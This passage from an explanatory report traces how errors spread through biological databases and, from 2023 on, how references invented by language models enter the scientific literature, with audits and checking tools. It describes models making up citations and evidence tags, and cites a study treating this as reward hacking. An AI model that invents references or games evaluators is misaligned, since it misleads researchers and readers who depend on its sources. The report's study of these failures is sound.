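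The long-run error rate depends heavily on how many entries laboratories test. It would be 24 percent if they tested 15 percent of entries, and 91 percent if they tested 0.5 percent. Better experiments would hardly help, since even perfect ones would only lower the rate in the main example from 50 to 49 percent.

The error rate also takes a long time to reach its long-run level. A database that starts without errors has to grow about 1,200-fold before it is halfway to that level, with a quarter of its entries wrong. GenBank, the US archive of DNA sequences, has doubled in size roughly every 18 months, and at that pace 1,200-fold growth takes about 15 years. A database can therefore seem reliable for years while its error rate is still rising.

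Copying only from tested entries would reduce the error rate in the example from 50 to about 7 percent if $\delta$ stayed the same. But $\delta$ would rise, because the nearest tested relative is usually more distant than the nearest relative of any kind, and copying from a more distant relative goes wrong more often. Even if $\delta$ rose to 20 percent, only 21 percent of entries would be wrong. This method requires a record of which entries have been tested, which many databases did not keep.

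### Enzymes with the wrong function

Measured error rates are often as high as those in the model. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) studied labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. They added errors at known rates, measured how much this reduced agreement between the labels of similar sequences, and used the result to estimate how many errors were already there. They put the error rate at 49 percent for labels based on sequence similarity and at 13 to 18 percent for the others. The 49 percent is close to the 50 percent above by coincidence, but the model would predict a higher error rate for labels based on similarity.

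*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) gave a more direct count. The study covered 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose chemistry was well understood, and 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to these families. Each sequence went through four checks in order: it had to resemble the superfamily (the wider group), resemble the specific family, contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, and score above a threshold set for that family. A sequence that failed any check counted as misannotated.

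Three of the databases relied mostly on automatic labels: GenBank's protein collection NR, UniProt's unreviewed section TrEMBL, and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. The average share of wrong labels in three of the six superfamilies was as follows.

| Superfamily | NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

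The superfamily with the highest error rate averaged more than 60 percent. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators review, the rate was at or near zero for four of the six superfamilies. But Swiss-Prot listed a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I even though an experiment had shown that it was a different enzyme. Schnoes and colleagues found the same mistake in NR.

About 85 percent of the errors in NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. One bacterial protein, for example, had the label "mandelate racemase" but matched a different family in the same superfamily, the fuconate dehydratases. Eleven other very similar sequences carried the same wrong name, which suggests that one mistake had spread.

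Misannotation rose from almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to NR in 1993 to about 40 percent of those submitted in 2005. The model's assumption that nobody corrects errors was close to the truth. When the team later went back to 111 of the wrong entries, 107 still had the same label, three had a corrected one and one no longer had a function listed.

These rates probably do not apply to proteins in general, because each superfamily contained related enzymes that catalyse different reactions, which makes copying annotations unusually risky. But the classifications seem sound within the families studied. The published literature contradicted only six of 1,155, and the method had correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins that laboratories tested afterwards.

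Later laboratory work found a similar problem in at least one class of enzymes. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 sequences from this class and found four activities that did not match the label. It inferred from these results and the sequences of the remaining members that at least 78 percent of the class might be misannotated.

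Schnoes and colleagues recommended naming only the superfamily when the evidence does not identify the family. They also wanted every label to carry an evidence code, a machine-readable tag that shows whether the label came from an experiment or from similarity. Software could then copy labels only from tested entries.

### DNA from the wrong species

A database entry can also name the wrong organism. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* explains that each record consists of a sequence and a description, which usually includes the species. If bacteria or human skin cells get into a bird or plant sample, their DNA is sequenced too and may be entered in the database as the bird's or plant's. The description then names the species the laboratory thought it had, as the label does on a misidentified flask of HeLa cells.

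Steinegger and Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, looked for DNA that was nearly identical in organisms from different kingdoms, such as an animal and a bacterium, which is very rare in nature. Their program, Conterminator, attributed the contamination to the organism in which the match lay on a short, isolated fragment. It found 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank (0.54 percent of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq, a more selective collection (0.34 percent). The paper's abstract swaps the two counts, but its title and results support the order given here.

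A small share of wrong entries can still mislead people. One group of 185 proteins was attributed to widely separated branches of bacteria, yet 166 of them were identical. The DNA almost certainly came from sheep, but a biologist might conclude that evolution had preserved a vital protein for a very long time. Even the human reference genome included about 18,000 letters that seem to come from a bacterium, in an alternative version of part of chromosome 10. Of 14,148 suspect proteins in NR, 7,359 had also reached UniProt.

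The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank, screened submissions for contamination, but its old method missed a lot of it. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, FCS-GX, which can match sequences that differ more from each other and so can detect contaminants from species that nobody has sequenced. On recent submissions it detected about four times as much contamination as the old screen. In April 2023 it flagged 23.4 million sequences in GenBank, with 2.9 million proteins annotated on them.

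Contaminated DNA made up 0.16 percent of the total, and this share had stayed about the same since 2017 despite better sequencing machines. Half of it came from only 161 genomes, so a few dozen cooperative submitters could have removed much of the contamination.

Errors in the reference data can also cause false alarms. Conterminator flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome, some because they matched a "plant" sequence that was contaminated with mouse DNA. The new tool's developers therefore removed likely contaminants from its reference database before using it on other genomes.

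NCBI began screening new submissions with the tool in May 2023 and also used it to clean RefSeq. By the time Astashyn and colleagues published their paper, contamination in the database had fallen from its 2020 peak by 90 percent in animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and by 53 percent in bacteria and archaea.

UniProt has since taken a different approach. UniProt (2025) announced a plan to keep mainly one representative set of proteins for each group of similar organisms, which could shrink the main database by 43 percent by its first release of 2026. The plan was meant to remove near-duplicates, not errors. It would leave fewer copies of a wrong label to copy from, but a wrong label on a representative protein would remain.

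### Who may correct GenBank

NCBI could clean RefSeq because it owns that collection. GenBank is an archive, and only the people who submitted a record can change it or agree to its removal.

This rule caused an open dispute in 2008, when Martin Bidartondo and more than 200 other researchers, many of them mycologists, published a letter in *Science*, *Preserving accuracy in GenBank*. Fungi are hard to identify, and the letter cited an estimate that up to a fifth of fungal DNA records might name the wrong organism. Submitters retire or leave the field, so the signatories wanted other researchers to be able to add corrections published in peer-reviewed work. GenBank accepted third-party annotations but stored them as separate records, with no warning on the original.

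David Lipman, then director of NCBI, rejected the idea. He told *Science* that changing people's records wholesale went against the purpose of an archive and would cause chaos. The rule is reasonable because an archive has to show what submitters reported, and an outsider's correction may also be wrong. But the mycologists wanted to add corrections without overwriting the originals, as in museum collections, where a later expert adds a new label to a dried specimen and leaves the old one in place. That would have kept the archive intact and still warned the next user.

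The rule works if the submitters respond. When Steinegger and Salzberg told the turkey genome team that 6,698 fragments of the genome, the most contaminated in RefSeq, were suspect, the team removed them and released a clean version. If submitters don't respond, a correction can only appear alongside the record. NCBI has since moved closer to the mycologists' position by marking 409 heavily contaminated GenBank genomes as "contaminated" in its own listings, without changing the submitted sequences.

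Curated databases can replace a wrong entry, as Cellosaurus can for cell lines. *Automatically extracting functionally equivalent proteins from SwissProt* reports that Swiss-Prot used the prefix "PROC" in its entry names for three different proteins in 40 species. After the problem was reported, curators corrected all the misnamed proteins by release 51.2. When the published evidence conflicts, curators can describe the conflict in the entry. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) gives the protein sirtuin-5 as an example.

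The drawback is the amount of work. UniProt now invites outside researchers to submit papers and annotations, which a curator checks before they appear. The mycologists wanted a similar system, but without the curator's check. Bateman and colleagues report that by mid-2024 these submissions had led to updates for 3,504 proteins, about one in 70,000 of those in the database.

### Gene names that turn into dates

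Some errors arise after the data have left the database. Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into one, so a list of genes opened in Excel may show SEPT2 as 2 September and MARCH1 as 1 March. Saving the file then erases the original names. In *Mistaken identifiers* (2004), Barry Zeeberg and colleagues warned of this problem and counted at least 30 gene names at risk, along with some 2,000 laboratory identifiers that Excel converts to very large numbers.

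The problem continued after the warning. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta scanned the spreadsheets that accompany papers in 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (about 20 percent) contained converted names. A second audit, *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned* (2021), covered 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 31 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the second audit used better software that also recognised dates stored as five-digit numbers. Still, the errors had clearly not declined after the 2016 paper was publicised.

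Most of these conversions probably affected only a few rows of a long table. A specialist can often guess that "2-Sep" was a gene, but software that reads the table will usually lose it.

In 2020 the committee that names human genes issued guidelines that changed the symbols Excel converts to dates, so that SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion in 2023. Renaming protects people who have never heard of the problem, whom 16 years of warnings had failed to protect. It cannot repair files already published, and old symbols will keep turning into dates wherever someone still uses them.

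### Protein names from a language model

Similarity searches leave many proteins unnamed because those proteins have no close relative with a useful label. In 2022, more than 50 million UniProt entries were named only "uncharacterized protein". UniProt and Google Research set out to name them with ProtNLM, a language model that translates an amino acid sequence into an English name. *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, published by EMBL-EBI, one of the institutes that run UniProt, announced over 40 million new annotations and quoted a curator who had found them "overall remarkably good".

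The model's developers trained it on names from both the reviewed and unreviewed parts of UniProt, after removing or standardising the poorer names. The unreviewed names are mostly copies, so the model could learn errors left by earlier copying. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), the developer Andreea Gane acknowledged that such methods can give names that "look plausible but are incorrect". Checking these names is difficult because a protein can have several correct names and there may be no other information about it.

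Users can check a name in a separate online notebook, which gives the model's score and its ten best guesses. Agreement among the guesses suggests that the name is right. Most people who look up a protein presumably never open the notebook.

An indirect test suggests that the first version made up some of its names. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2023) reasoned that a model that is guessing should give related proteins many different names. The diversity of names was 19 percent in groups of related proteins with no known function and 10 percent in groups whose function was well described. The difference is in the expected direction, but it cannot show which names are wrong, and a model could give a whole family the same wrong name.

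In its next release, 2022_05, UniProt combined several models, some of which also took account of the species, and renamed proteins for which the new prediction scored higher. Nobody seems to have published a count of the names that UniProt changed or withdrew. Bateman and colleagues gave a total of 28 million proteins in 2024, down from the original 40 million, but this does not show that UniProt withdrew names, because entries also leave the database for other reasons, such as duplication.

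By then the initial names had spread. MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers, offers files of ProtNLM names taken from release 2022_04, the release before the update. Correcting a name in UniProt does not change those files.

### Deep-learning predictions of enzyme function

*Functional annotation of enzyme encoding genes using deep learning* (2023) presented DeepECtransformer, a model that predicts an enzyme's EC number, a four-part code for the reaction it catalyses. The model assigned EC numbers to 464 unlabelled genes of the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers tested three of the proteins these genes encode in the laboratory and reported that all three had the predicted activity.

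One of the three was YciO. The model had given it the function of a related protein, TsaC, which helps to modify the molecules that carry amino acids during protein production. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied both proteins more than ten years earlier and knew that this was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even if it makes extra YciO. YciO catalysed the reaction in the test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC. This weak activity may be left over from an ancestor, and it does not establish that the reaction is YciO's function in the cell.

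De Crécy-Lagard and her team then checked 453 of the predictions by hand against databases and published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the known function | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Same function repeated for many proteins | 126 | 28% |

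The model made some mistakes that a biologist would hardly make. It identified one protein as an enzyme for making mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It called 12 proteins histidine kinases, although none resembled any known histidine kinase and experiments had already shown that eight did something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that the model predicts functions that are common in its training data when the sequence contains little information about what the protein does. Many of the correct answers did not really test the model, because they were already in the version of UniProt that supplied its training data.

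The last row of the table is less certain than the row above it, because there isn't experimental evidence against every repeated prediction. The genes were also a hard sample, because they were the ones biologists had failed to label in one of the best-studied organisms. The critique accepts that such models can transfer known functions to closely related genes. But the 2023 paper presented its predictions as new knowledge, and only three of the 453 were both correct and missing from UniProt. Of the three laboratory confirmations, the critique upheld one, left one open and rejected YciO.

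The critique does not report that anyone withdrew the predictions, but it did find a possible warning sign of errors. When the model was right, a few amino acids, often ones known to matter for the reaction, accounted for most of its decision, whereas hardly any part of the sequence affected it when the model was wrong. A database could use this pattern to hold back doubtful labels, though someone would first have to test it on proteins outside this sample.

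Newer models write whole descriptions and can also imitate the evidence. UniProt ends a statement about function with a tag that gives an evidence code and the PubMed number of the supporting paper. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) trained a model to write such statements, and the model produced the tags too. Among its predictions that cited literature, 96.9 percent gave at least one PubMed number that was not in the real entry, and only 3.5 percent shared any number with it. The grading ignored the tags, so a description could score well with the wrong paper attached. Copying these descriptions into a database would defeat the purpose of evidence codes, because software that accepts only labels with published support would accept them unless it also checked the papers.

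## 2023 to 2026: invented references in the scientific literature

The protein model that attached the wrong PubMed numbers to its descriptions made a common kind of error. Language models also invent references, and since 2023 authors have published thousands of them without checking. These are among the easiest AI errors to count, because whether a cited work exists is a yes-or-no question and indexes list most existing works.

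### How a model invents a reference

A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece likely to follow the text before it. References have a rigid form, with names, a year, a title, a journal, page numbers and often a DOI. If thousands of papers cite a work, its reference appears many times in the training data, and the model can often reproduce it. For a less cited work, the model still fills every field with something likely, without checking that the fields all belong to the same work.

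In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one such reference, to a supposed 2022 review of single-session treatments in mental health. The article does not exist, but the listed first author works on that subject and has published with both of the listed co-authors. The volume and page numbers fit the journal. The DOI begins like the journal's real DOIs but does not resolve.

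*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that a later stage of training makes models more likely to invent citations. In that stage, developers reward models for answers that evaluators prefer, and an evaluator who doesn't look up a citation will find an invented one as convincing as a real one. The study is designed to test this explanation by comparing versions of the same model from successive stages of training.

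In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references when they cannot search the web. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4 percent of 24,518 responses, the title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The rate was 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a very small model, and 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3 percent.

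This was a hard test because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself made up, so the original published paper contained no correct answer. People also rarely ask for a reference this way, and many chatbots now search before they answer.

Searching helps most when the tool searches an index of real papers. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design that leaves a model almost no chance to invent anything:

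1. The tool retrieves passages from the index, each with its own code.
2. The model writes its answer and cites only the codes.
3. Ordinary software checks that every code belongs to a passage the tool retrieved.
4. The software replaces each code with the full reference from the index.

The model never writes an author's name or a title. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, later tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found that these tools almost never invent references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a list of real papers to cite from, and in the first round at most 1.2 percent of any model's citations were not on the list. A chatbot that searches the open web has less protection, because the web already contains invented references.

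### Invented references before AI

Some of those references appear to predate ChatGPT. Tay examined one that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, although its supposed authors had written only similar works. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021. Tay admits that these dates may be wrong, because the papers came from very poor outlets. But people have always been able to produce such a reference by merging two similar papers or misremembering a title.

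Other authors then copy the invented reference. Tay cites research by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who estimated that only about 20 percent of people who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copy the reference from someone else's list, much as software copies labels from one protein entry to another.

The existence of invented references does not show that AI produced them. Tay wrote in 2025 that nobody had good data on how much AI had added to the problem. Any estimate of AI's contribution has to subtract the errors that people were already making.

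### Counting across 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. They came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10 percent sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text journal papers.

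The researchers extracted every reference and looked for its title in an index they had built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, a similar database. This matched 95.1 percent. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. Next they extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which cut the share to 1.54 percent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the references still unmatched, and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several other papers citing the same title.

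Some references in papers from before chatbots still matched nothing, because they were badly formatted or because the indexes had missed real works. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then climbed sharply. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as their method's error rate and counted only the excess as invented.

| Source | Papers | References (millions) | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
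|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

(The last monthly figure is evidently for the whole archive, not the sample.)

The data end in August 2025. If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references that year.

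This method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones. Suppose a collection receives 100,000 references a month, and the number that software cannot match to anything has risen from 500 to 900. About 400 of the 900 are probably invented, but the software cannot distinguish them from the 500 ordinary failures. Anyone who accused a writer of inventing a reference because it was among the 900 would be wrong more than half the time.

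The subtraction also works only if ordinary failures stayed at their old rate. If authors had started citing more obscure sources for some other reason, some of those real references would be counted as invented. Zhao and colleagues have fairly good evidence that AI is the main cause. Across arXiv's subfields, the excess was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers suggest that by then people were using AI to find references as well as to polish prose, which is plausible but untested.

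The estimate is probably low in other respects. A reference with a real title and invented authors counts as real, and so does an invented title that several papers already cite.

Most of the invented references were scattered across many papers, with a few among the genuine references in each. In arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. In PubMed Central, the rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is a partial exception, because its share of heavily affected papers rose by 2 points. Because the problem is mostly so dispersed, journals would not eliminate it by blocking a few paper mills.

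Papers with invented references tended to have less experienced authors. Before 2023, their last authors had published 27 to 73 percent fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers, depending on the collection. Invented references were also more common in papers by small teams than in those by large ones. A newcomer is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people who might notice it.

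### What moderators and editors let through

arXiv's moderators don't check reference lists systematically, but they reject many of the worst manuscripts for other reasons. In 30,981 rejected submissions, the rate of invented references had reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent references passed moderation. Taken together, these figures imply that the rejected manuscripts held only about 6 percent of all references submitted, so moderators could turn away the worst papers and still let most inventions through.

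Journals did little better at removing invented references. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, the team checked the published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. The top tenth of journals by impact had clearly lower rates of invented references and the bottom tenth had clearly higher rates, but between them the rates did not fall steadily as impact rose.

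The 85.3 percent figure doesn't cover manuscripts that journals rejected, since the team could trace only preprints that reached publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker to publishers, said the checker flags roughly ten times as many possible problems in submissions as in published work. This is a vendor's comparison of different sets of papers, but it suggests that journals stop many invented references by rejecting the whole manuscript, though they seldom correct the reference lists of manuscripts they accept.

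### Why the published rates differ

The widely quoted figure that one biomedical paper in 277 contains an invented reference comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They audited 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and, unlike Zhao's team, tried to identify each invented reference.

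The team kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number and compared the work listed under that number with the work the citing paper described. They used software and a language model to filter out mismatches caused by formatting errors or abbreviated titles. They then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was in none of them. This left 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

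For *Nature*'s analysis, Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 all the flagged works were real, and the other 13 were unclear. Naddaf and Quill calculate that the same rate (65 in the full sample of more than 4,000) across some 7 million scholarly publications would mean more than 110,000 with invalid references.

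| Study | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed number leads to another work, and title is in no database | 2025 | 0.22% of papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | The same | Early 2026 | 0.36% of papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | Reporters could not find the cited work | 2025 | 1.6% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in titles that match nothing, PubMed Central | August 2025 | 0.27% of references |

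The last row gives a share of references, so its rate is far higher than those in the first two rows, although the numbers look similar. The PubMed Central papers in that study had about 51 references each, so 0.27 percent is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The *Lancet* team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or one for every 195 papers. The two studies covered much the same archive, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 27.

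The PubMed numbers probably explain much of this. The *Lancet* team excluded the 23 percent of references without a PubMed number, and an invented paper has none of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that few journals ask authors for these numbers, so software used by publishers or the archive presumably added many of the wrong numbers. If so, the audit could detect an invented reference only when software had mistakenly matched it to a real paper. The same reader found over 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists that credited both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

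*Nature*'s hand count also suggests that the *Lancet* figure is much too low. *Nature*'s count is itself a minimum, because the reporters checked only 100 publications and the tool had flagged a few hundred more. But it has no baseline from before AI, so some of the 65 publications may contain human errors.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of one invented reference for every seven papers may be too high for PubMed Central. It is hard to reconcile with a rise of only 1.4 percentage points in the share of papers with a few unmatched references, unless many of the new invented references are in papers that already had an unmatched one. The true rate is probably between the two studies' estimates. Both studies show a rise with no sign of levelling off.

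Computer science conferences have higher rates of invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent meeting. According to Naddaf and Quill, the share of affected papers rose from about 0.3 percent in 2024 to 2.6 percent in 2025. Invented references appeared later in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

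### How many papers publishers have corrected

At the time of the *Lancet* audit in February 2026, publishers had corrected or retracted only about 45 of the 2,810 papers. This count is based on *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Maxim Topaz, which gives the share without a correction or retraction as 98.4 percent. Many of the remaining papers were only months old, so this rate is not yet comparable with the record on false cell lines, and publishers may have acted on more of them since.

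Journals do not always respond quickly to complaints. In November 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a paper criticising PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published work. PubPeer users soon reported that five of the paper's references did not seem to exist, including a supposed *Nature* article by a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found the paper unchanged.

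*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* withdrew in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or more references it returned were invented, and nobody compared them with the originals. Ordinary reference software would have done the conversion correctly. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its own education journals, who could not explain the fake references in it.

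Opinion on whether to retract these papers is divided, much as it is over false cell lines. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that any paper with an invented reference should be retracted. They reasoned that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and would check more carefully if they faced retraction. Guillaume Cabanac, who studies problem papers, compared a paper with an invented reference to a plane with missing bolts. Topaz and David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist, think retraction should depend on what the reference supports. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would treat an invented reference as fabricated data when the references are the evidence, as in a review article.

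The narrower rule seems better. According to Topaz, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and many of these were probably honest mistakes. In one such case, the *International Dental Journal* corrected a garbled reference to a preprint by Cabanac two months after Cabanac reported it. But in one surgical paper in the audit, 18 of the 30 references were invented, and a correction would hardly be enough. Review articles need particular care because they depend on their sources, and their rate in the audit was 57 percent higher than that of other papers.

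### An index entry for a work that does not exist

An uncorrected reference can acquire its own record. Google Scholar extracts the references from the papers it covers and tries to match each one to a document. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]", and count further citations to it. This is useful for printed books and other real works that are not online. But Google Scholar cannot distinguish these works from invented ones, so an invented article can also get an entry and a citation count.

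Someone who checks the reference then finds what looks like confirmation. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the reference with 43 citations. It replied that the paper existed and gave as evidence another journal's page that had cited it. A paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

Zhao and colleagues found that references to nonexistent publications that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. This weakens their method, because its last step accepts a title that several papers cite, and an invented reference is more likely to pass the more often authors copy it.

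OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create these entries, which makes them safer for checking references. However, loose matching can attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper is then credited with a citation it never received, and the invented reference is hidden.

For now, models seem to invent new references more often than they repeat existing fakes from memory. In the test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues compared the models' answers for the 50 passages with the fake references originally published there. The average similarity between titles was low, at 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1 percent of cases. This suggests that existing fakes spread mainly through copying and searching, though this may change as later models train on more of the affected papers.

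### AI-written papers in Google Scholar

Google Scholar also lists whole papers of doubtful origin. An early study, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), searched it for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". The researchers read the 227 papers they found and judged that 139 involved undisclosed or deceptive use of ChatGPT.

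Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. Copies had already spread to sites such as ResearchGate, with the 20 papers on health at 46 web addresses and the 27 on the environment at 56. A retraction by the original journal would not reach those copies, just as withdrawing the face datasets did not reach existing copies of them.

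The study showed that such papers get into Google Scholar, but its method could find only papers whose authors had left a chatbot's remark in the text. It did not estimate how many papers AI had helped to write, and the telltale phrases come from models that few people still use. Topaz and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that 89 percent of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. When signs of AI use are that common, they no longer identify suspicious papers, so it is more useful to check whether a paper's references exist.

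### Automatic checks and their false alarms

Publishers have started using software to check references. Frontiers flags about 5 percent of manuscripts for possible reference problems, and IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns. The organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had the company GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in its 2026 submissions. GPTZero sent 9,000 of them for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed that a citation was invented.

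Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had a problem, such as a wrong DOI, mismatched authors or no sign that the work existed.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
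| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The last column shows each tool's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The best tools missed very few faulty references, but about half of their flags were false alarms, often because they misread the PDF or the databases had gaps. Precision would be far lower on ordinary papers, where much less than a third of references are faulty. Suppose 0.27 percent of references are invented, and a better tool catches all of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of genuine references. Among 100,000 references, it would flag 270 invented ones and 997 genuine ones, so only 21 percent of its flags would be correct.

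That is still good enough for an editor. At 50 references per paper, there would be about one false alarm for every two papers, which a person can clear in minutes. It isn't good enough for rejecting papers automatically or publishing a list of guilty authors.

AI systems that audit published papers for invented references face the same difficulty, and their precision varies widely:

- The *Lancet* team's system reached 91 percent in a check of 500 entries by three reviewers. It filtered its results several times to do so, and the team did not measure how many inventions it missed.
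- At least 65 of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool ranked as most suspicious contained an invalid reference.
- For *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers examined 464 flagged references and could confirm only 30 as inventions (6 percent), though they set a strict standard.
- The Decoder, a news site, reports a test in which GPT-5.2 caught about 78 percent of 467 invented references but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine ones, a precision of about 21 percent.

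Zhao and colleagues add that a language model used as a checker may bring biases of its own into the count.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of reference checks like the one that showed RetractoBot's emails had no effect, so the available evidence is indirect. According to 李 and 梅, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that they already use automatic checks and had found no invented references in their published papers, but journals of that rank would have few anyway. The ACL conference provides better evidence that checks catch what reviewers miss. Its final check in 2026 found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted. Checking at that stage, or before review, seems well worth the effort even without a trial, because an invented reference caught before publication needs no correction and gets no index entry.

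### arXiv's bans and its limit on submissions

arXiv has tried penalties. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Invented references count as such evidence, and so do a chatbot's leftover remarks. CERN Courier reports that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. After the ban, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically for three papers, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

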